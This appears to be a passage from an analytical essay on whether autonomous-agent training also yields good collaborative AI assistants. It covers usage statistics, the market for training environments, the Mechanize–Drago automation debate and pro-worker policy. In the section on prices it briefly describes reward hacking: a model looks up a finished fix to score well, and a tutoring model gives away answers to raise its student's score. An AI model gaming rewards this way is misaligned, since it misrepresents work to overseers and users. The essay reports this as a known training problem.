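Pochampally also gave three of the models written rules specifying when to act and when to ask. The models made the right choice 97–100% of the time, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. Similarly, in the earlier results, GPT-5-mini solved many more vague software tasks once its instructions encouraged questions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash collaborated much better in one harness than in another. None of these changes altered the models' weights, so at least part of the shortfall comes from the models' disposition, not a lack of ability.

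The models could also use the answers they received. When Pochampally replied "yes" to 120 simple requests for permission, the model went ahead in 117 cases. A plain "yes" worked less well for questions about timing or alternatives, which needed a fuller answer.

However, whoever writes a rule has already decided which situations call for a question, so the model only has to recognise whether the rule applies. A user who has to write a rule for every kind of task is making many of the judgements they wanted the agent to make.

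A better test of skill would tell the model to check with the user when it is unsure, without saying which cases are doubtful, and then give it the ambiguous tasks to carry out with tools. If the model asked in most of the cases where people wanted a question and in few of the others, it would mainly have needed the reminder. If it asked about everything, or still failed to ask before permanent deletions, it would also lack some of the skill. Pochampally proposes a similar experiment that would vary whether the ambiguous tasks mention permission.

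Until someone runs it, the evidence points to a mixture. Strong models can ask questions, and clear instructions make them ask more often. It is harder to get models to ask at the right time this way, especially weaker ones. The small models that Bao and colleagues tested, for example, asked far more when prompted but gained little from it.

### The same models in different products

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers some support for fungible competence. It divides usage into automation, where Claude completes a task with little input, and augmentation, where the person uses Claude to develop ideas, check work or learn. In September 2025, Anthropic found that automation made up 77% of business use through its programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, and about 50% of use in the chat product.

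In the chat product, augmentation made up 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

The 77% figure is more out of date. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that automation had fallen sharply in traffic through the programming interface. By then, a large share of that traffic came from Claude Code, which splits a coding job into many small requests. Anthropic's system labels these as separate tasks, so the fall may partly reflect this labelling rather than people working more closely with Claude.

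A comparison in Anthropic's June 2026 report controls for some of these differences. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Claude Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code for the same kind of output. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code.

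Claude Code users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of models, more often (54% of sessions compared with 10%). But among sessions that used Sonnet, a smaller class, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

These figures show that one model can be useful for both assistive and autonomous work, which is evidence against the view that the two need entirely different models. The model may still be better at one than the other. A user who went through 13 rounds on a blog post might have enjoyed shaping the text, or the first 12 drafts might not have been what they wanted. If autonomous training had made Claude a somewhat worse partner, people might still use it in the same way because they had no better alternative.

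Users may also make up for a model's weaknesses. In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months gave it fewer outright orders and iterated more. Claude judged their conversations successful 3–4 percentage points more often than newer users' conversations about the same kinds of task. The longer-term users may have learned to work around its faults, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it, leaving more successful users in the sample.

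### What usage records leave out

People choose which jobs to give an agent, so the jobs on which it would be hardest to work with may never appear in its logs. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the job themselves. *SWE-chat* also omits sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, because the recording tool publishes only sessions linked to committed code.

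Differences between individual developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy respondents reported giving an agent, while the type of work explained 2.1%. If one model works independently for longer stretches than another in the logs, its users may be more willing to delegate.

Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Anthropic estimated from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude asks more often on complex tasks, so its rate of asking might rise just because people give it harder work.

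Logs also cannot show how a model was trained. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but a record of Claude asking a good question looks the same whether Claude learned to do so from practice with users, from autonomous tasks or from the text it learned to predict in pretraining.

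## What developers choose to train on, and whether another choice could last

A developer's purchases give some indication of how it trained a model, which usage logs can't show. The best public account of the trade in training tasks is still the set of interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They interviewed 18 people, nine by call and nine in writing, at startups that sell environments, newer AI developers and the leading laboratories. The sellers have a reason to describe a growing market, but their accounts of prices and demand mostly agreed with the buyers'.

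### What the laboratories buy

Mathematics and coding environments came first and are still the most plentiful. Interest in mathematics may now be shrinking. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Demand for coding is still strong, and the tasks have become more like an engineer's daily work, with a code editor, GitHub and an issue tracker.

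Barber and Denain describe office workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or making slides from a brief, as a major area of growth. One founder expected these to "explode" during 2026 because laboratories look for work that is both valuable and easy to measure. Interviewees also wanted longer jobs that cross several programs. Interest in practice with users over several exchanges was growing too, but Barber and Denain list it only among "a few other directions".

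Much of this ranking is due to how easily success can be measured. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* points out that developers have so far applied reinforcement learning mostly where success is easy to verify, for example by checking an answer or running tests. It is much less clear how to score a model that tutors a student or helps someone do a job.

Companies that want full automation have the same difficulty. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) set out the plan of Mechanize, a startup that sells environments. They write that a code change is easy to grade against thorough tests, but that it is far harder to grade how well an agent serves customers who don't have a full technical specification in mind. They argue that without a way to grade such work, nobody can know whether an AI can act as an independent engineer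 or will only save engineers time.

A developer might buy interactive environments to replace people, because an agent that takes over an engineer's job has to find out what customers want, as the engineer did. The developer's purchases of these environments would therefore be a poor measure of its commitment to assistance.

The interviews probably also understate how much training involves people. Laboratories build some environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret, and one founder had recently seen substantially more of this. Some of these developers have material that outside sellers lack. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can build training tasks from what its users do, and simulated users seem to need messages from real users to be useful. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method in which people's judgements of responses determine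 the reward. People in the industry tend to class it separately from environments, so it isn't counted in spending on environments.

A later example from the Chinese company Z.ai fits the same pattern. In August 2026 it launched GLM-5.3, an update focused on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* explains that the company kept the underlying model from GLM-5.2 and got its gains mainly from a larger amount of later training. Much of the difference between the two versions therefore comes from the choice of what to train on.

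ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that Z.ai had AI agents build the simulated developer workstations and programming tasks in which the model trained. If agents can do this well, varied environments will become easier to build. But this will happen fastest where an agent can also write a reliable grader, which again favours autonomous tasks.

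### Prices

Barber and Denain's figures vary widely, but they give a sense of scale:

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| A copy of a website | $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One contract | $300,000–$500,000, or $1 million and more per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

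Suppose a laboratory buys a $300,000 copy of Slack and 300 tasks at $1,000 each. The package costs $600,000, or $2,000 per task. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory also spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each task, which would add $720,000. It uses this estimate to argue that cheap, low-quality tasks waste expensive computing, an argument that also helps it sell better tasks.

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for half a million tasks. That budget is still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

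At these prices, money is probably not the main obstacle to interactive training. King and Flanigan turned 500 existing software tasks into conversations while keeping the original tests, so a laboratory that already owns autonomous tasks can get a simple interactive version without paying for new ones. Using real people would cost more. Some interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 attempts at a task. If each of 64 attempts took half an hour of a person's time at $50 an hour, people would add $1,600 per task. That is comparable to the price of the task itself, but the laboratory would pay it on every pass through the data, and training would have to wait for people to reply.

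Several interviewees said the main constraint on the trade was making more tasks without lowering their quality. They worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job, for example by looking up the finished fix in a later version of the code. A simulated user gives a model one more thing to exploit. In the tutoring experiment described earlier, the model raised its student's score by giving away the answers.

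### Spending as evidence about transfer

Laboratories' purchases are some evidence that transfer is incomplete, meaning that practice on a hard task doesn't improve every other ability equally. If it did, a laboratory could buy only cheap mathematics problems and would have no reason to pay $300,000 for a copy of Slack. Laboratories are in a good position to know, because they can run transfer experiments too large for most outside researchers. Erdil and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that reinforcement learning tends to produce models that are very good at the narrow tasks they practised and don't generalize well beyond them.

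But the purchases would make sense even if transfer were very good. Suppose that practice on office tasks would raise a model's success rate in accounting software by 10 points, and practice on coding alone by 8. Transfer would then provide 80% of the benefit. A laboratory with large sales to accountants might still pay $1 million for the other two points, particularly if a competitor already had them.

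Laboratories may also buy varied environments because they expect variety to produce general ability. Erdil and colleagues regard poor generalization as a data problem, and predict that richer and more diverse environments will give models more general skills. On that theory, a laboratory buys many different environments so that its models also improve at jobs it has no environment for. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees similarly wanted tasks that build on common skills rather than unrelated tasks.

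Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. One interviewee said that a laboratory might discard a task once a model solves it about 70% of the time, and move on to harder ones. A laboratory would therefore have to keep buying new tasks even if it trained in only one field.

The mathematics figures are ambiguous in the same way. Demand for mathematics tasks may be falling because training on them transfers poorly, or because laboratories already have plenty of them and their models have become very good at mathematics. The founder who said mathematics transfers poorly may be right, but also sells other kinds of task and so has a financial interest in the claim.

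Laboratories' spending on practice with users is even weaker evidence about whether autonomous practice also makes a model a good partner. They might spend little because they have found that it does, because they have no reliable grader for practice with users, or because customers pay more for finished work. Only the first reason concerns transfer. No laboratory has published a matched comparison of the two kinds of practice, which would settle the question.

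### The argument that substitutes will win

Some people think the choice of environments hardly matters in the long run, whatever the experiments show. Mechanize builds environments that imitate software work and sells them to leading laboratories. Its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy. In its essay *The future of AI is already written*, the company calls the choice between agents that automate whole jobs and tools that merely assist workers a "false choice". Drago quotes the essay at length in *Technocalvinism* to answer it.

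Mechanize argues from history that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Inventions, it says, tend to appear soon after their prerequisites. The company estimates that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Mechanize also points out that Spain and the Aztec empire both developed irrigation, currency and professional armies without any contact with each other.

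Mechanize accepts that governments can hold back a technology when a good substitute exists. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Mechanize thinks AI has no good substitute either, because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that declined to use it would fall far behind. The company agrees that AI will assist workers in the short run, but attributes this only to the limits of current systems.

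A simple calculation shows why this argument has force. Let p_A be the agent's chance of success alone, p_T the chance when a person works with it, V the value of success and c the cost of the person's time. Leaving aside the cost of the agent, which is similar in both cases, it pays to include the person when

(p_T − p_A) · V > c.

An agent might succeed at a $1,000 job 80% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a person whose time costs $40. The person adds $150 of value and is well worth including. If the agent improves to 93% alone and the team stays at 95%, the person adds only $20, and an employer would save money by leaving them out.

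Training the model to be a better partner can delay this. If it needed only $15 of the person's time instead of $40, including them would be worthwhile again. But whenever the agent alone performs as well as the team, the left side falls to zero and any cost is too high. This reasoning holds even if assistance and autonomy use different skills.

The calculation leaves out jobs where the person knows something the agent can't learn elsewhere. An agent that never asks has to guess which way the user wants a table sorted, however good it is at sorting. Even an agent that fully replaced a worker would still have to consult the customer. In other cases, the purpose of the work is for the person to do it. A student who wants to learn algebra gains little from a machine that does the exercises.

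### The argument that the order can change

Drago's reply depends on which kind of AI is developed first. If tools that help people arrive early and become good and cheap, they may stay competitive for a long time, even if someone later builds full substitutes. People may then keep more of their economic power.

Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on toys but didn't use it for transport. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These cases count against the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the claim about competition, because most of the world did eventually adopt wheels. Drago replies that a theory can't be proved wrong if its predictions have no deadline, which is fair, but such predictions can still be true.

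Renewable energy is a better example. For a long time, solar power cost more than coal. Governments and investors paid for it to avoid the damage from burning coal, and the price fell as production grew. Drago thinks the same could happen with AI that helps people complete tasks. Workers who fear replacement would pay for tools that keep them employable, and this "countermarket" would finance the early, unprofitable years. Workers also outnumber large employers, so companies selling to workers could test products on more people and improve them faster.

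Talented researchers could also influence what developers train on. Drago argues that AI depends on a small number of people, citing a reported $1 billion offer from Meta to a single researcher. If enough of them chose to work on assistive AI, developers of autonomous AI could not easily replace them with money alone.

The analogy with solar power has a weakness. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so customers needed no reason beyond price to choose solar. A tool that needs its user's time is a different product from a finished job, so Drago's market depends on people wanting to stay involved. Workers have good reason to want that, but their employers may not.

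Training environments also seem to weaken the argument about faster improvement. Drago expects laboratories to learn slowly about automation because large companies have long buying cycles. But a laboratory can train a model on a copy of Slack without waiting for a customer, and Barber and Denain found significant growth in office workflows of this kind. Copies are least adequate for training assistance, because they would have to simulate a person.

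Assistive products may even speed up automation. Erdil and colleagues expect engineering to be automated by training models first on data from professionals doing the work, then with reinforcement learning. A company whose tool works alongside thousands of engineers could collect a lot of this data, including corrections that show what the engineers know. Drago's preferred design would limit this, because each person would control a model trained on their own data.

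Drago wants the investment made early because a market that depends on ordinary people as customers would shrink if automation reduced their wages. Drago acknowledges that success isn't guaranteed. Part of the case, written in 2025, rested on the weakness of agents at the time, and they have become much more capable since.

Drago also observes that Mechanize is recruiting, which would be unnecessary if the future it predicts were certain. But Mechanize says the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, which would explain the recruiting. Yet if one company can bring automation forward by several years, another can presumably bring assistance forward too, and so influence which comes first.

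Both sides have a commercial interest in their positions. Mechanize earns money when laboratories buy environments for automating work, and it needs engineers who believe in that goal. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing models aligned to individual users and would benefit if investors and researchers believed in the countermarket.

### Two separate claims

People who say that the choice of training tasks doesn't matter may mean that the skills are the same, or that market incentives will override any difference between them. The two claims are independent of each other, and their combinations have different consequences:

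| | Substitutes win in the market | Assistance keeps a large market |
|---|---|---|
| Skills carry over fully | Autonomous training also produces good assistants, though employers may have little use for them | One kind of training serves both markets, and product design decides how people use the model |
| Skills are partly separate | Assistants are worse than they could be unless someone pays for special training | Special training for assistance can pay for itself |

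Mechanize's essay is about incentives. The company's founders can't easily claim that all skills carry over, because they wrote that models trained by reinforcement learning generalize badly, and they sell specialized environments as the remedy. Drago's argument depends on the order of investment making a difference, which is most plausible in the bottom row. If skills carried over fully, money spent on autonomous agents would improve assistants just as much, and the two technologies would advance together.

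Training experiments can test only the claim about skills. They could show that training with users produces better partners, but not that anyone would pay for them. Evidence about incentives has to come from the market, for instance from whether customers pay more for a better partner when a good autonomous agent is available. Strong sales of autonomous agents would not settle the claim about skills, because the agents could sell well without being good partners.

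The habits view makes the choice less urgent in either market. If a model trained to work alone needs only an instruction or a short period of extra training to become a good partner, a developer could spend years on autonomous training, lose little by it, and switch to assistance whenever customers wanted it. But if the missing skill takes a long time to build, a developer that neglected it could fall far behind.

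### Companies that say they train for collaboration

The startup humans& raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion in January 2026, three months after its launch, to pursue the approach in the bottom right of that table. One founder, Andi Peng, cited Anthropic's approach as a reason for leaving that company. "Anthropic is training its model to work autonomously", Peng told the New York Times, as quoted in Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood*. Peng added that Anthropic liked to highlight how many hours its models could work without a person. This is the view of a former employee who co-founded a competitor, and Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

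*Humans& lavora a un modello AI per la collaborazione umana*, a Tom's Hardware Italia article that draws on a TechCrunch interview, describes the founders' method. They plan to use reinforcement learning over long periods in which several people and several AIs interact. They want the model to remember its users, plan, revise and follow a job through over time. Eric Zelikman, the chief executive, wants it to ask questions as a colleague would, with some understanding of what each question is worth. The company had no product when it raised the money, but Zelikman says one might replace shared tools such as Slack or Google Docs.

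Scale Venture Partners, one of its investors, writes in *announcing our investment in humans* that the model will learn to help users clarify their intent, propose plans and negotiate trade-offs. The firm adds that the approach draws on Zelikman's early work on training language models to simulate users. Felicis, another investor, criticizes current training for rewarding whatever looks right immediately, when a group's success depends on consequences that take much longer to appear.

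There is some support for this diagnosis. Wu and colleagues got better conversations by rewarding responses for their effect on the next few exchanges than they would have by judging each response alone. The criticism applies less well to agents, which already train on multi-step jobs and are rewarded at the end. Basing rewards on later results also makes learning harder. If a three-week project fails, the reward gives little evidence of whether a question asked on the second day was a good one.

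Training with several people raises another difficulty that a single-user environment avoids, because the people may want different things. Zelikman's example is a company choosing a logo. Suppose three colleagues rate logo A at 9, 5 and 4 out of 10, and logo B at 5, 7 and 5. A has the higher total, 18 against 17, but two of the three prefer B. A grader that adds up the ratings would reward the model for steering the group to A, and one that counts votes would reward it for B. The designer has to decide what a good outcome for a group is before the model can learn to produce it.

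These are the stated plans of founders and their investors. A high score from the company's own simulated users would be weak evidence that the method works, since Suh and colleagues found that training with a role-playing user could raise such scores without making real people prefer the model. humans& could provide better evidence by running the matched comparison described earlier on an open model already trained for autonomous work, such as GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai planned to release. If the copy trained with people did little better, that would support the general-skill view, and the finding would come from a company that would benefit from the opposite result.

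Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, announced a similar aim in February 2025, saying it wanted to build systems that work with people instead of focusing only on fully autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, released in October 2025, lets researchers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's hardware using their own training loops. They can train a model with simulated users or without any user interaction. Tinker also makes the matched experiment easier for university groups that lack their own computers, which may be the more useful contribution to this question.

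### What economists propose

Some economists share Drago's aim but rely less on the market to achieve it. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued that researchers, companies and governments all have excessive incentives to favor machines that imitate and replace people. Workers lose bargaining power when machines replace them, but if machines let them do new things, they are still needed and can claim a share of what they produce. He also sees more potential in assistance, because automation alone only reproduces work that people already do.

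Taxes are one of the incentives. If a task costs $40 in wages or $45 in software, an employer would choose the person. With a 25% tax on wages and none on software, the person costs $50 and the employer chooses the software, even though it uses more resources. *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), a policy memo by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, proposes taxing employers equally whether they employ people or buy equipment and algorithms. This would lower c in the earlier formula, so including a person would be worthwhile in more cases.

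A tax change would affect training only indirectly, by changing which products sell. The same memo proposed public funding for research on technology that complements people, and a centre of expertise in government to advise on which tools suit public education and health care. The funding could pay for things that laboratories have little reason to provide, such as trials with real users or shared records of real collaboration, made with the participants' consent.

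But helping a user is not always good for workers. In their 2026 work on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson distinguish tools that create new tasks for skilled people from tools that let less experienced people do what experts already do. A model that guides a novice through an electrician's job could score well on team performance and still lower electricians' pay. Developers who train only for team performance might produce many tools of the second kind. An environment for new tasks would be harder to build because the designer would have to invent work that nobody does yet.

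In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson called for "centaur evaluations", in which people and models complete tasks together. Benchmarks influence what developers train for, because developers compete on them and sellers build tasks that resemble them. If a benchmark scores only the finished work of a model acting alone, a developer gets no credit for a model that saves its user an hour of correction.

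Governments could make scores on such a benchmark affect sales. A public hospital system, for example, could require evidence that nurses work better and faster with a model before buying it, and pay more for larger improvements. Developers would then have a reason to train models to work with nurses, even if autonomous agents sold better elsewhere. The tests would have to use real nurses, because a developer could train its model to suit simulated ones.
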